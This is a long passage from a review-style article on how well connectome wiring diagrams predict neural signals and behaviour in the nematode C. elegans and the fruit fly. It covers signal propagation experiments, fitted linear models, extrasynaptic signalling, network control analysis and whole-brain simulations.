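A count of the synapses between two neurons covers only the direct path, so Randi and colleagues needed a simulation to work out what the whole diagram predicts. They used an established type of model, described by Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz (2013) in *Investigating dynamical properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome through full-network simulations*. It represents each neuron's voltage with differential equations and treats chemical synapses and gap junctions separately. Randi and colleagues averaged the connection strengths from four connectomes and took the signs from data on which transmitters and receptors each neuron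 makes. They assumed excitation where the sign was ambiguous, and set the remaining parameters to values common in worm modelling.

In a simulation based on the wiring diagram, researchers injected current into each neuron in turn and compared the peak voltage change in every other neuron with the calcium response in real worms. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured ones. But R² over all pairs was below zero, so the simulation's predictions were less accurate than using the average measured response for every pair. Some pairs with almost no predicted response had large measured ones.

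Wrong connection strengths and signs could have caused this, so the researchers fitted both to the measured responses, allowing only connections found in the connectome. Agreement improved but remained poor.

The researchers also tried to predict which neurons are active together when nobody stimulates them. Synapse counts predicted this badly, and the simulation did somewhat better. The best predictions came from combining the measured responses, especially when the researchers started the activity in six neurons. They had chosen those six because using them gave the best agreement, which makes the result look stronger than it is. But in the study's 2022 preprint, the measured responses predicted better than the anatomy even when every neuron was driven. The measured responses reflect the strengths, signs and timing of connections, as well as any connections missing from the anatomy, so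 this comparison can't show which of these would most improve the anatomical model.

Earlier work had pointed to this mismatch. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that a team led by Eviatar Yemini compared the connectome with whole-brain recordings in 2021 and found no correlation between them. Some neuroscientists refused to believe the result, and others saw it as the ordinary difference between hardware and software. An independent team replicated it a year later.

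### Signals that bypass the synapses

Some of the missing connections may be extrasynaptic. In extrasynaptic signalling, neurons release neuropeptides and other molecules that diffuse through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. Neurons store many of these molecules in packets called dense-core vesicles and need the protein UNC-31 to release them. A worm without a working *unc-31* gene should therefore lose much of its extrasynaptic signalling but keep its ordinary synapses and gap junctions.

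Randi and colleagues repeated their experiment in 18 such mutants. Many functional connections remained, but a smaller proportion of neuron pairs were connected than in the other worms. The mutants' responses also matched the anatomical simulation better, though still poorly, as would be expected if the simulation's errors came partly from signals it left out.

The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. The simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to RID. All three responded strongly in worms with working *unc-31*, and the responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. All three types also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. Every wired route from RID to these neurons takes at least two steps and depends on a single synaptic contact that appears in only one of the four connectomes. RID was too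 dim for the researchers to record reliably, so they included trials without confirming that the laser had activated it, which weakens this evidence.

They then searched the whole atlas for pairs that were functionally connected in ordinary worms but, on good evidence, not in the mutants. They found 53, most of which had a matching neuropeptide and receptor. Signals between these pairs were about as fast as those between other pairs, although biologists usually associate neuropeptides with slower changes in how excitable a neuron is.

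These 53 pairs appear to depend wholly on extrasynaptic signals, but a signal could cross a synapse first and then diffuse, and it would still disappear in the mutant. The search is also based on the assumption that the mutation has not changed the wiring. But it misses any pair that communicates both by synapse and by diffusion, because some response would remain in the mutant, so Randi and colleagues regard 53 as a lower bound.

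### A linear model fitted to the responses

The same laboratory later reached a much more favourable result for the connectome. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, fitted a noisy linear dynamical system to the recordings from the atlas. In its simplest form, a model of this kind is

x(t+1) = W x(t) + B u(t) + ε(t)

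Here x(t) lists every neuron's activity at time t, u(t) indicates which neuron the laser is stimulating, B sets how strongly stimulation excites each neuron, and ε(t) is random noise. W is a table of weights, where W_ij is the effect of neuron j on neuron i one step later. For two different neurons, W_ij must be zero unless the connectome has a synapse from j to i. W_ii sets how much of its own activity neuron i keeps from one step to the next. The recordings determine the signs and sizes of all the weights that are allowed to be nonzero.

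Suppose neuron 1 connects to neuron 2, and neuron 2 to neuron 3, with both weights equal to 0.5. Each neuron also keeps half of its own activity at each step. If we stimulate neuron 1 once and ignore the noise, the model gives:

| Step | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Neuron 3 responds to neuron 1 even though no synapse connects them. The fitted model can likewise predict responses between unconnected neurons by passing signals through intermediate ones.

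Creamer and colleagues stimulated neurons in the model and compared the results with responses in worms they had not used to fit it. The model's responses matched those of individual neurons 92% as well as repeated measurements matched each other. The model also accurately predicted the activity of held-out neurons from that of the others.

To test whether the wiring mattered, the researchers fitted models with shuffled connectomes, which had equally few connections but in the wrong places. These models made much worse predictions than those with the real connectome. Adding connections that the real connectome lacks did not improve the predictions.

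The shuffled connectomes are the most important part of this result because they test whether the specific wiring matters. A table of the average response for each pair of neurons might also have predicted the new worms' responses well, since these worms received the same type of stimulation as the old ones, but it would work whatever the wiring was. The linear model has far fewer weights to adjust than the table has entries, because only about 9% of the possible pairs in the head have a direct connection. If any sparse network could have fitted the responses, the shuffled connectomes would have done as well as the real one.

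*Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity* (Mi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) had already reported a similar benefit with a more detailed model, which simulated every neuron's voltage. That model predicted the activity of withheld neurons significantly better when constrained by the connectome. The stronger claim for the linear model concerns responses to stimulation, which test cause and effect more directly.

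A linear model can't be exactly right, since doubling the input to a neuron won't double its response forever. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* uses a more realistic equation, in which gap junctions respond to the difference between two neurons' activities and a chemical synapse has no effect until the sending neuron's activity passes a threshold. The atlas experiments may have somewhat favored a linear model, because the researchers stimulated neurons only modestly and one at a time. They did not test whether stimulating two neurons together produces the sum of their separate effects.

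### Why the scores are so different

The two studies differ mainly in how they chose their models' parameters. Randi and colleagues mostly tested the connectome together with other researchers' estimates of signs, strengths and timing, so an error in any of these could spoil the prediction. Creamer and colleagues asked whether any set of weights on the real wiring could account for the responses, a test that a wiring diagram can pass even if it fails the first one.

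The preprint by Randi and colleagues suggests a reason why refitting the weights helped so little. To make the fitting easier, they assumed a linear network that had settled into a steady state. They then put the fitted weights back into the full simulation, where neither assumption holds, so the weights that were best for the simplified model may have been poor for the simulation.

Assuming a steady state also discards timing. Creamer gave The Transmitter the example of a neuron that excites its neighbour, which then silences the first neuron. The first neuron's activity rises and then falls, but a model of the settled network includes only the end result. A model fitted step by step can use the whole sequence. Randi and colleagues also compared the peak of a simulated voltage with the average of a real calcium signal over 30 seconds. A brief, strong response and a long, weak one can have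 the same average but very different peaks.

The measures also differ. Randi and colleagues scaled all the simulated responses by one constant to fit the data but did not allow an offset, so a predicted response of zero stayed at zero. As with the model whose predictions were all five too high, an offset error can make R² negative even when predictions and data correlate closely. The simulation's predictions surely did not correlate that closely with the data, given how poorly it predicted spontaneous activity, but a negative R² does not mean that they contained no information.

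Noise also affects the two scores differently. R² penalizes the model for all measurement noise, including the noise in pairs measured once or twice. Creamer and colleagues compare the model with the reproducibility of the data, so a noisy response lowers the standard as well as the score. Their 92% is therefore a share of that reproducibility, which could itself be modest, and not a share of the variance.

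The model's correlation may be less than 92% of the ceiling. If reproducibility means the correlation between two sets of recordings, it is lower than the true ceiling on a model's correlation. For example, if reproducibility is 0.5, the ceiling is about 0.71. A model with a correlation of 0.46 would then match 92% of the reproducibility but only 65% of the ceiling.

Both studies also pool many worms. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* argues that maps averaged over trials help in understanding what groups of neurons generally do, but miss changes over seconds to minutes. Worms can learn within a minute, and behavior varies between individuals. A model with constant weights, fitted to many worms, predicts a typical worm's response but could be quite wrong about a particular worm.

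### How much room is left for extrasynaptic signals

The linear model has no extrasynaptic connections, but its success is compatible with the *unc-31* experiments. Andrew Leifer, who led both studies, told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires". The 53 pairs are only 4% of the functional connections in the atlas, so a model could get all of them wrong and still have a high average score.

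A model fitted to the wiring diagram could also predict neural signals correctly for the wrong reason. Randi and colleagues note that wires connect any neuron to any other in at most four steps. If a signal travelled by diffusion, a fitted model may therefore be able to reproduce it by strengthening a wired route. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (Kinger, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in inferring connections from recordings, where the estimated strength of a connection also includes effects that pass through unrecorded neurons. An unrecorded neuropeptide could distort the fitted model's weights in much the same way. The shuffled connectomes also offered indirect routes but performed poorly, which suggests there are limits to how well a model can reproduce signals through the wrong routes.

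The finding that extra connections did not help is weaker evidence against extrasynaptic signals than it looks. The Transmitter reports that a model with no connectome constraint also did poorly. That model can represent everything the constrained one can, so it must have done worse because the data were too few or too noisy to fit all its weights. The same problem could hide real extrasynaptic connections. Creamer said that wireless signals might be very important for individual connections, and that differences between animals could make their overall contribution look smaller than it is.

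The *unc-31* mutants would provide a better test. If the mutation doesn't change the wiring, a model that contains only wires and is fitted to ordinary worms would predict the same responses in the mutants. It would wrongly predict that URX, ADL and AWB still respond to RID. A model can therefore predict responses in new animals well and still fail when someone removes a mechanism whose effects are included in its fitted weights.

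In a 2023 map of the worm's neuropeptides and receptors, the average neuron has more potential neuropeptide connections than synaptic ones. The map doesn't show how common neuropeptide signaling is, because two neurons may have the right molecules without using them to communicate. Leifer's laboratory plans to measure neuropeptide release directly with optical sensors.

### Comparing the two maps as networks

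The wiring and the measured signals can also form very different networks, even if most signals follow the wiring. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compares the two for the 188 neurons in the head. The wiring network has 3,250 connections, and the signalling network has 1,151.

They used an algorithm to divide each network into communities of neurons with similar patterns of connection. It found 20 communities in the wiring and 6 in the signalling. The exact numbers probably don't matter much, since Emmons divided the whole worm's connectome into 10. But the two sets of communities hardly match, scoring 0.105 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance. Forcing both networks to have 6 communities, or both to have 20, made the match worse.

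The exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons formed a distinct community in both networks. Only two synaptic connections link these neurons to the rest of the nervous system. Even so, they were much more strongly linked to other communities in the signalling network than in the wiring.

Dvali and colleagues also compared the two networks' "rich clubs", the groups of highly connected neurons that are densely connected to one another. Only AVEL and AVER, a left-right pair of neurons involved in backward movement, belonged to both clubs.

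None of this contradicts the linear model. In the three-neuron example, the wiring has two connections, but the signalling network has three because neuron 1 also affects neuron 3 indirectly. In a network of 188 neurons with feedback and inhibition, such effects could rearrange the communities and hubs considerably. Dvali and colleagues suggest that extrasynaptic signals and synapses with no detectable effect also contribute. Their result does rule out the common shortcut of reading a neuron's influence directly from the number of its synapses.

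The wired hubs may still matter. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a 2026 study, cites experiments in which inhibiting several hubs together disrupted the pattern of correlated activity across the brain. Dvali suggested to The Transmitter that the hubs might be active only in certain contexts or internal states. The atlas comes from worms held still, so it could easily underestimate neurons that act mainly during movement.

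## How well the nematode's wiring diagram predicts its behaviour

A wiring diagram could predict behaviour well even if it predicts neural signals badly, because behaviour is coarser and many patterns of neural activity can move a worm forward. Some studies of worm behaviour use little besides the wiring. Others start from recordings of the worm's neurons, sometimes ignoring the wiring, and a few add a model of the body. Predicting a worm's movements from neural recordings can be useful, but it doesn't test the wiring diagram.

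### The touch circuit

A worm touched lightly near the head backs away, and one touched near the tail crawls forward. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and colleagues identified the neurons responsible by killing neurons with a laser and testing whether the worm still reacted. According to *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*, a 2014 review, three neurons (AVM and the ALM pair) sense touch near the head and trigger backward movement, and the PLM pair near the tail triggers forward movement.

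In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017) describe the rest of the circuit. Backward escape depends on the neurons AVD and AVA, which signal to one set of motor neurons, while forward escape depends on PVC and AVB, which signal to another. Later experiments have confirmed parts of this. *Interlocked transcription factor feedback loops maintain and restore touch sensation* (2025) cites ablation, light stimulation and calcium recording experiments, all of which show that PVC is essential for the response to tail touch.

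Researchers used the wiring diagram to pick good candidates, but they had to kill those neurons with a laser to find out which ones mattered for escape. A sixth touch neuron, PVM, responds to touch towards the tail, yet worms can escape without it, and PVM alone can't make them escape. Tracing connections in the diagram doesn't show which neurons are needed either. Yan and colleagues found that removing any single class of neuron from the diagram leaves a path from the touch neurons to every muscle.

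### Counting independent signals

Yan and colleagues therefore borrowed a stricter criterion, controllability, from engineering. A system is controllable if suitable input signals can bring it to any state. They predicted that killing a neuron would impair movement if it reduced the number of muscles that the touch neurons could control independently.

Their simplest example has three nodes. A signal u enters node 1, which connects to nodes 2 and 3 with strengths a and b:

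dx₁/dt = u

dx₂/dt = a x₁

dx₃/dt = b x₁

If a = 1, b = 2 and all three nodes start at zero, then x₃ is twice x₂ whatever the signal does. The signal reaches nodes 2 and 3 but can't control them separately, so it can bring them to (1, 2) or (3, 6) but never to (1, 0).

A test devised by Rudolf Kalman extends this to larger networks by listing the directions in which a signal can push the system directly, through one connection, and through two. Here the directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Only two are independent, but controlling three nodes requires three independent directions. A second signal into node 2 would add the direction (0, 1, 0) and make the system controllable.

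In the worm, a few touch neurons can supply many independent signals, because copies of a signal that travel by routes of different lengths arrive at different times. But one group of seven muscles is driven by only five motor neurons, so at most five of those muscles can move independently. One of the five neurons is PDB, a little-studied cell in the tail. Killing PDB reduces the number of muscles that can move independently from five to four, although all seven still receive some input.

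Yan and colleagues applied this method to a network of 279 neurons and 95 muscles. They calculated that an intact worm can control 89 of its muscles independently, then removed each of the 103 classes of neuron from the network in turn. Removing any one of nine classes reduced the number of independently controllable muscles: seven large classes of motor neurons, AVA and PDB. When they repeated the analysis with motor neurons as the targets, they also identified AVB, AVD and PVC.

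Researchers had already linked 11 of these 12 classes to movement, and motor neurons would be expected to matter for controlling muscles. The remaining class, PDB, was a new prediction. Yan and colleagues made another by removing the six neurons of the DD class one at a time. DD04, DD05 and DD06 belong to a group of 13 motor neurons driving 15 muscles, so losing any one of them leaves one fewer muscle under independent control. DD01, DD02 and DD03 belong to a group of 27 neurons driving 16 muscles, so losing one of them does not reduce the number under independent control.

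### What happened when researchers killed the neurons

The team killed five of these neurons in separate groups of worms, filmed the worms crawling on food, and compared them with worms that had gone through the same procedure without losing a neuron.

| Neuron killed | Predicted loss of muscle control | Worms tested | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | Yes | 43 | Fewer deep turns towards the belly (63.8%, against 81.9% in controls) |
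| DD02 | No | 52 | No significant change |
| DD03 | No | 21 | No significant change |
| DD04 | Yes | 18 | Less bending, as with DD05 |
| DD05 | Yes | 48 | Less tail movement when crawling forward |

All five results agree with the predictions. The two negative results are valuable because a researcher who measures many features of a worm's posture will find some difference after killing almost any neuron. The sample for DD03 was small, but a similar number of worms was enough to detect the effect of DD04.

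The evidence for PDB is good but perhaps less certain than it looks. The difference in turns had a P value below 0.0005, but the test seems to have treated the turns as independent even though each worm made several. The other differences in posture had P values between 0.015 and 0.043, and the researchers compared several measures. The calculation was also about responses to touch, whereas the worms in the films were crawling spontaneously. The results support the idea that these neurons help to control movement in general.

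The method predicts that a neuron matters but not what it does. For example, it could not have predicted that worms without the PDB neuron would lose their preference for turning towards the belly. Its prediction for the DD neurons was more specific, because it included an effect on the rear muscles.

Towlson, Vértes and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework* that the method also missed neurons. Killing SMB or RIV clearly changes how a worm moves, but neither was among the 12 classes. Like PDB, RIV affects the worm's preference for belly-side turns, and researchers had predicted its role just from the fact that it connects only to muscles on the belly side of the head. A neuron's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that movement doesn't need it.

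### Why signs and strengths were unnecessary

The control calculation doesn't use the signs or strengths of connections, which is surprising given how much they matter for predicting neural signals. In the three-node example, changing a and b to other nonzero values alters which combinations of x₂ and x₃ the signal can reach, but not whether it can control the two nodes separately.

Differences in time constants can affect how many nodes a single signal controls. Suppose that activity fades quickly in node 2 and slowly in node 3. A pulse raises both, but after a while node 2 is almost back at zero and node 3 is still active. Carefully timed pulses of a single signal can bring the two nodes to any combination of values. The number of controllable muscles therefore depends on how similar the muscles are.

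Towlson and colleagues assume that all muscles respond at one rate and all neurons at another, and say that nobody has explored the more realistic case in which each cell has its own rate. Even tiny differences between muscles could then raise the formal count. But exploiting those differences would take strong, precisely timed signals, so the count based on two rates may still be a good guide to what a real worm can do.

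The list of important neurons also depends on how the model represents gap junctions. The 2017 analysis represented each one as a pair of ordinary connections, one in each direction. Towlson and colleagues now suspect that this exaggerates how much control the worm has, because current through a gap junction flows only one way at a time. Without gap junctions, the model still made all the original predictions and added several neurons to the list. Most of these have known roles in movement, but nobody had yet linked AVJ and PVR to it, so those two could provide a further test.

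Errors in the map seem to matter less. The predictions held when Yan and colleagues randomly deleted 420 weak connections, about 14% of the network. The prediction for AVA was the least robust, which is odd because AVA is one of the best-established neurons for backward movement. That prediction became less reliable as they added or rewired connections.

*Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* extends the calculation to all 38,781 pairs and 3,580,779 triples of neurons. Experimenters could test only a tiny fraction of these, but testing a random sample of pairs would be fairer than testing a few neurons chosen because they are interesting.

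### Simulating the whole animal

Control theory relies on as few assumptions about dynamics as possible, but a whole-animal simulation has to include a rule for every neuron, a set of muscles, and a body that pushes against its surroundings.

The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began publishing in the 2010s. According to Haspel and colleagues, the physics of swimming and the properties of the muscles were fairly well established. For the nervous system, modellers had the connectome, an atlas of cell positions, and a partial list of the ion channels that determine each neuron's electrical behaviour. They had to fill in the strengths of the connections themselves.

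OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* describes c302 (2018) as the project's framework for modelling the nervous system at several scales. The list also includes data for checking a simulation at each level: electrical recordings from single neurons, the signal propagation atlas for the network, and a database of how normal and mutant worms move.

A simulated worm that crawls realistically is weak evidence for its neural model, because the modellers knew in advance how worms crawl. It is therefore essential to check the model below the level of behaviour too. Haspel and colleagues add that it is practically impossible to infer the interactions between neurons from behaviour, since many different neural properties would produce the same movements. They call OpenWorm a huge step in the right direction but think the data for a faithful simulation were missing all along. In their view, nobody had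 simulated an entire nervous system by 2023. A newer simulation, MetaWorm (2024), combines a brain, a body and an environment, and OpenWorm lists it as key related work.

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes c302 among the simulated systems on which AI agents run experiments and propose mechanisms. Across 26 problems from six sciences, Claude Fable 5.1's mechanisms scored 47.4% for predictive accuracy, close to the 48.8% for human scientists' mechanisms. But they supported only 42.4% of the insights experts were looking for, against 69.7% for the human ones. Even a perfect explanation of c302 would be an explanation of a simulation, which may work quite differently from a worm.

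### Recording neurons and behaviour together

More recent models avoid some of OpenWorm's guesswork by using recordings from moving worms. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (2023), Atanas, Kim and colleagues recorded about 143 neurons in the head of each worm for 16 minutes while measuring its speed, head bending and feeding. In 40 more worms, they also identified the neurons by type.

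Researchers fitted a model that estimates each neuron's activity from the worm's recent behaviour. About 59% of the neurons encoded at least one behaviour, meaning that their activity varied consistently with it. The neurons most often encoded the worm's speed and direction of movement.

A neuron that encodes backward movement may cause the movement or only receive signals about it. Atanas and colleagues tested some of the neurons directly. Silencing a group of neurons that encoded speed changed how fast the worms moved, and stimulating the ASG neurons, which were active during backward movement, made worms reverse. For most neurons, the recordings do not show whether the activity causes the behaviour or results from it.

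### Switching between forward and backward movement

Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, used these recordings to study how worms switch between crawling forward and reversing. They simulated only 15 neurons, most of which earlier experiments had linked to one direction or the other. The input to these neurons is the recorded activity of another 112, which the model does not simulate.

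In the model, the connectome determines which neurons connect and how strong the gap junctions are. Morrison and Young estimated the signs and strengths of the chemical synapses from 22 recordings, and set the model's overall speed so that it switched direction about as fast as real worms. They inferred the direction of movement from which group of simulated neurons was more active.

The simulated neurons switched at irregular intervals, much as the recorded ones did, and stayed in each state for an average of 12 to 20 seconds. When the gap junctions were removed from the model, the switches remained strong, but neurons in the same group no longer switched together. When the chemical synapses were removed, the neurons still switched together, but the switches were weak and unclear. This suggests that chemical synapses make the switches strong and distinct while gap junctions coordinate them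 within a group, which experimenters could test in worms.

The match in switching is less impressive than it seems, because the 112 recorded neurons already carry information about which way the worm is moving. In a real worm, many of them receive signals back from the 15 neurons in the model. Playing back their activity therefore gives the model much of the information it is meant to predict. Running the model with shuffled wiring, as Creamer and colleagues did for the fitted linear model, would show how much the connectome contributes.

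Morrison and Young also replaced the recorded activity of some sensory neurons with artificial pulses. Activating ASH or AWC produced more and longer reversals, as in experiments. Activating ASE slightly lengthened forward runs, although in worms the left ASE neuron lengthens them and the right one promotes turns. Activating OLQ produced very long forward runs, whereas in worms OLQ helps the animal withdraw its head and avoid touches to the nose. The only OLQ connections in the model are gap junctions with forward neurons, so this result was almost inevitable.

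Even the correct results for ASH and AWC depended on more than wiring, since the excitatory signs came from the recordings. The signs are also uncertain, as the model has RIM inhibiting AVA, while a study based on gene expression predicts that RIM excites it. Morrison and Young conclude that switching must be very robust, since the model reproduces it despite such disagreements. But if switching is that robust, reproducing it is not good evidence that the signs are right.

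### Predicting posture from twelve neurons

Cohen and Dunkel (2026), in *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics*, modelled movement more directly, without using the connectome. Their model describes a worm's posture with four numbers and has four behavioural states: moving forward, reversing, turning towards the belly side and turning towards the back. Each state has its own rule for how posture changes, and a standard formula for thin bodies moving through fluid converts those changes into movement.

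To connect this to the brain, Cohen and Dunkel measured how active 12 neurons were, and how fast their activity was changing, in each state. They then reversed the calculation. Suppose that a neuron is highly active during 80% of reversals but only 10% of the rest of the time, and that a worm spends a fifth of its time reversing. If we see the neuron highly active, the probability that the worm is reversing is

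(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.67

Combining the activity of 12 neurons over time gives a much more certain answer. On two minutes of recordings withheld from training, the predicted sequence of states closely matched the real one, and the postures looked similar. The model needed less than ten minutes of data. The model does predict behaviour, although two minutes is a short test.

Cohen and Dunkel also calculated which patterns of neural activity should steer a worm along a chosen path, and their simulated worm traced letters. Nobody has tried this in living worms. Steering a living worm would be a much harder test than predicting withheld recordings, because it would work only if the 12 neurons cause the worm's movements.

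### Neurons that change what they encode

Any fixed rule for reading behaviour from neurons also has the problem that neurons can change how they encode it. When Atanas and colleagues fitted their model separately to the first and second halves of each recording, they found that about 31% of the neurons that encoded behaviour changed how they did so, often many at the same moment. Some stopped encoding a behaviour, and others began to encode a different one.

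The researchers then changed the worms' state by heating the area around the head by 10°C for one second. For minutes afterwards, the worms reversed more and ate less. About 35% of the neurons that encoded behaviour changed their encoding at the time of the heating, compared with 24% in unheated worms. The heat therefore seems to account for only part of the change.

Before the worm was heated, four types of neuron (MC, M3, M4 and AIN) were active in bursts that coincided with feeding. After the heating, the bursts continued, but the worm no longer fed during them. A model trained on data from before the heating would have wrongly predicted feeding during these later bursts.

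The wiring presumably did not change in those few seconds, and the connection strengths need not have changed either. Two other neurons, MI and M1, became more active after the heating, and Atanas and colleagues suggest that they may inhibit feeding. If feeding depends on MC's activity minus M1's, for example, MC's effect could be unchanged and M1 could be cancelling it. So the way neurons encode behaviour can change while the wiring stays fixed, but predicting behaviour from the wiring diagram also requires knowing the state of the rest of the network.

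### Which behaviours the wiring predicts

Wiring has predicted behaviour best when researchers already knew which cells receive the stimulus and which muscles respond, and asked only which neurons in between were necessary. It can sometimes identify the part of the body that a neuron affects. Yan and colleagues point out that the connectome alone cannot distinguish how two behaviours are controlled if they have the same inputs and outputs. Predicting how quickly or strongly a worm will respond also requires the signs and strengths of the connections, which their method leaves out.

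Some behaviours depend little on the wiring between neurons, and even a perfect connectome would not contain the rhythms of the worm's feeding or defecation. OpenWorm cites a 1989 experiment in which Avery and Horvitz killed the nervous system of the worm's feeding organ with a laser, and the organ kept pumping. It also cites evidence that calcium waves in the intestine coordinate defecation, which happens about every 50 seconds.

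Nobody has yet predicted in any detail what a worm will do next, even from its neural activity. Atanas and colleagues could use a worm's present neural activity to estimate its speed up to 20 seconds earlier, but not to predict its future speed. They used a simple linear method and recorded only neurons in the head, so a better model might predict future speed. But the worm's next move may also depend on what it encounters, or on small random events in its neurons.

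No one seems to have combined the connectome with independently measured connection strengths and timing, put the result in a simulated body, and correctly predicted how a freely moving worm responds to a new perturbation. Haspel and colleagues think the measurements are feasible. They estimate that one automated setup could stimulate and record about 50,000 worms a year, enough to measure the effects of stimulation for all roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons.

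## Fly and fish models, and what wiring leaves undetermined

Wiring diagrams have predicted more in the fruit fly than in the worm. Software can estimate from microscope images which transmitter each fly neuron releases, and so whether the neuron probably excites or inhibits its targets. Researchers can also activate or silence many individual types of fly neuron in living animals and compare the results with a model's predictions. The fly models below use the transmitter estimates, so they test the wiring together with the estimated sign of each connection (excitatory or inhibitory), and usually with synapse counts as a stand-in for connection strength.

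### A whole brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,000 neurons of an adult fly's brain. They treated each neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, one of the simplest models of a neuron that fires spikes. Inputs raise or lower the neuron's voltage v, which leaks back towards its resting level of −52 millivolts. If v reaches −45, the neuron fires and resets. With time in milliseconds and g standing for the neuron's synaptic input, the equations are

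20 dv/dt = −52 − v + g

5 dg/dt = −g

When a neuron fires, each of its synapses adds 0.275 to the target neuron's g, or subtracts 0.275 if the firing neuron is inhibitory. By these equations, a single spike must arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Few connections are that large, so a neuron usually fires only when several inputs arrive close together. The constants are the same for every neuron, and all came from earlier work except the 0.275, the model's one free parameter.

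The main tests concern feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of them made real flies extend the proboscis. It predicted that the other 95 would not activate MN9, but four of them also made flies extend the proboscis.

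The model got 101 of 106 predictions right (95%), but always predicting "no extension" would have gotten 92 right (87%). A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that trigger extension, with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions the researchers tested, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this screen.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both parts. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings confirmed this. The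 difference is larger than the synapse counts alone would suggest. In the model, it arises because the second group also excites inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect.

The failures have plausible explanations. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so activating an inhibitory neuron by itself has no effect. In the fly, activating the inhibitory neuron Phantom triggers feeding, perhaps because Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron. The model also failed on Usnea, a neuron that seems to rely on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues did not expect the model to predict exact firing rates, so it succeeded mostly at predicting which neurons respond and which matter for a behaviour.

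### An untrained brain and nerve cord

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer et al., 2026) used the same parameters with a newer connectome. This one includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so signals can travel from the sense organs to the leg muscles' motor neurons. The network has 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses, and the researchers did not train or retune it.

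The researchers began with 15 pathways whose functions were known from experiments, and wrote down what would count as success before each test. They activated one group of neurons, measured the response of its target, and repeated the test on a rewired network where each neuron had the same number of inputs and outputs, with the same signs, but random partners. Seven of the 15 pathways passed. For example, visual neurons that detect an approaching object made the fly's escape neuron fire about 45 times a second with the real wiring and not at all with the rewired version.

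Some of the seven passes are weaker than others. Minnick and colleagues report that the 0.275 was originally set so that sugar would activate MN9, so the sugar pathway's pass is not fully independent evidence. Two other passes involve steering neurons, which met the agreed criterion by raising the activity of leg neurons on their own side. But in the simulated body, more activity on one side turns the fly away from that side, whereas activating these neurons makes a real fly turn towards it.

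In the model, pathways generally worked if they supplied at least about 2% of their target's input synapses. The escape neuron supplies only 0.5% of the input to the motor neuron for jumping and could not activate it. In real flies, gap junctions also connect these two cells, but the connectome doesn't include them. The pathway worked when the researchers added a connection by hand, equivalent to 104 synapses on each side.

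They then placed the network in a simulated body and had 20 simulated flies search nine arenas for a total of 32 odour sources behind various walls. They also tried a smaller task with three sources. The mushroom body in the table is a part of the fly brain that learns about smells. "Valence" is calculated from its output as the activity of neurons that promote approach minus the activity of those that promote avoidance.

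| Network | Sources reached in nine arenas (of 32) | Sources reached in smaller task (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 | 3.00 |
| Rewired | 5.80 | 0.10 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 | 0 |
| Rewired, valence fixed at 1.44 | not tested | 2.55 |
| Mushroom body removed, valence fixed at 1.44 | not tested | 3.00 |
| Real wiring, valence fixed at 0 | not tested | 0 |

With the real wiring, the flies reached 95% of the 32 sources. With the rewired network they reached 18%, and a random walk at the same speed reached about 7% (2.20 sources), so the specific wiring makes a difference. But it contributes less to the navigation than these scores suggest, because a hand-written formula computes the turns. The formula compares the odour on the left and right, and steers the fly towards the stronger side if the valence is positive or away from it if the valence is negative. Another formula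 steers the fly around walls.

The network's contribution to following the odour is therefore a single number, and the last three rows of the table show that a constant can replace it. The number was already nearly constant. In all 180 runs with the real wiring, the mushroom body's output neurons averaged between 153.7 and 154.9 spikes per time step. Since 75 of these 104 neurons count as approach neurons, strong activity across the group would probably produce a positive valence whatever the odour. The rewired network scored badly because very little activity reached the mushroom body. The experiment shows that the real wiring carries activity from the odour receptors to the right output neurons, but it doesn't show that the wiring computes a route.

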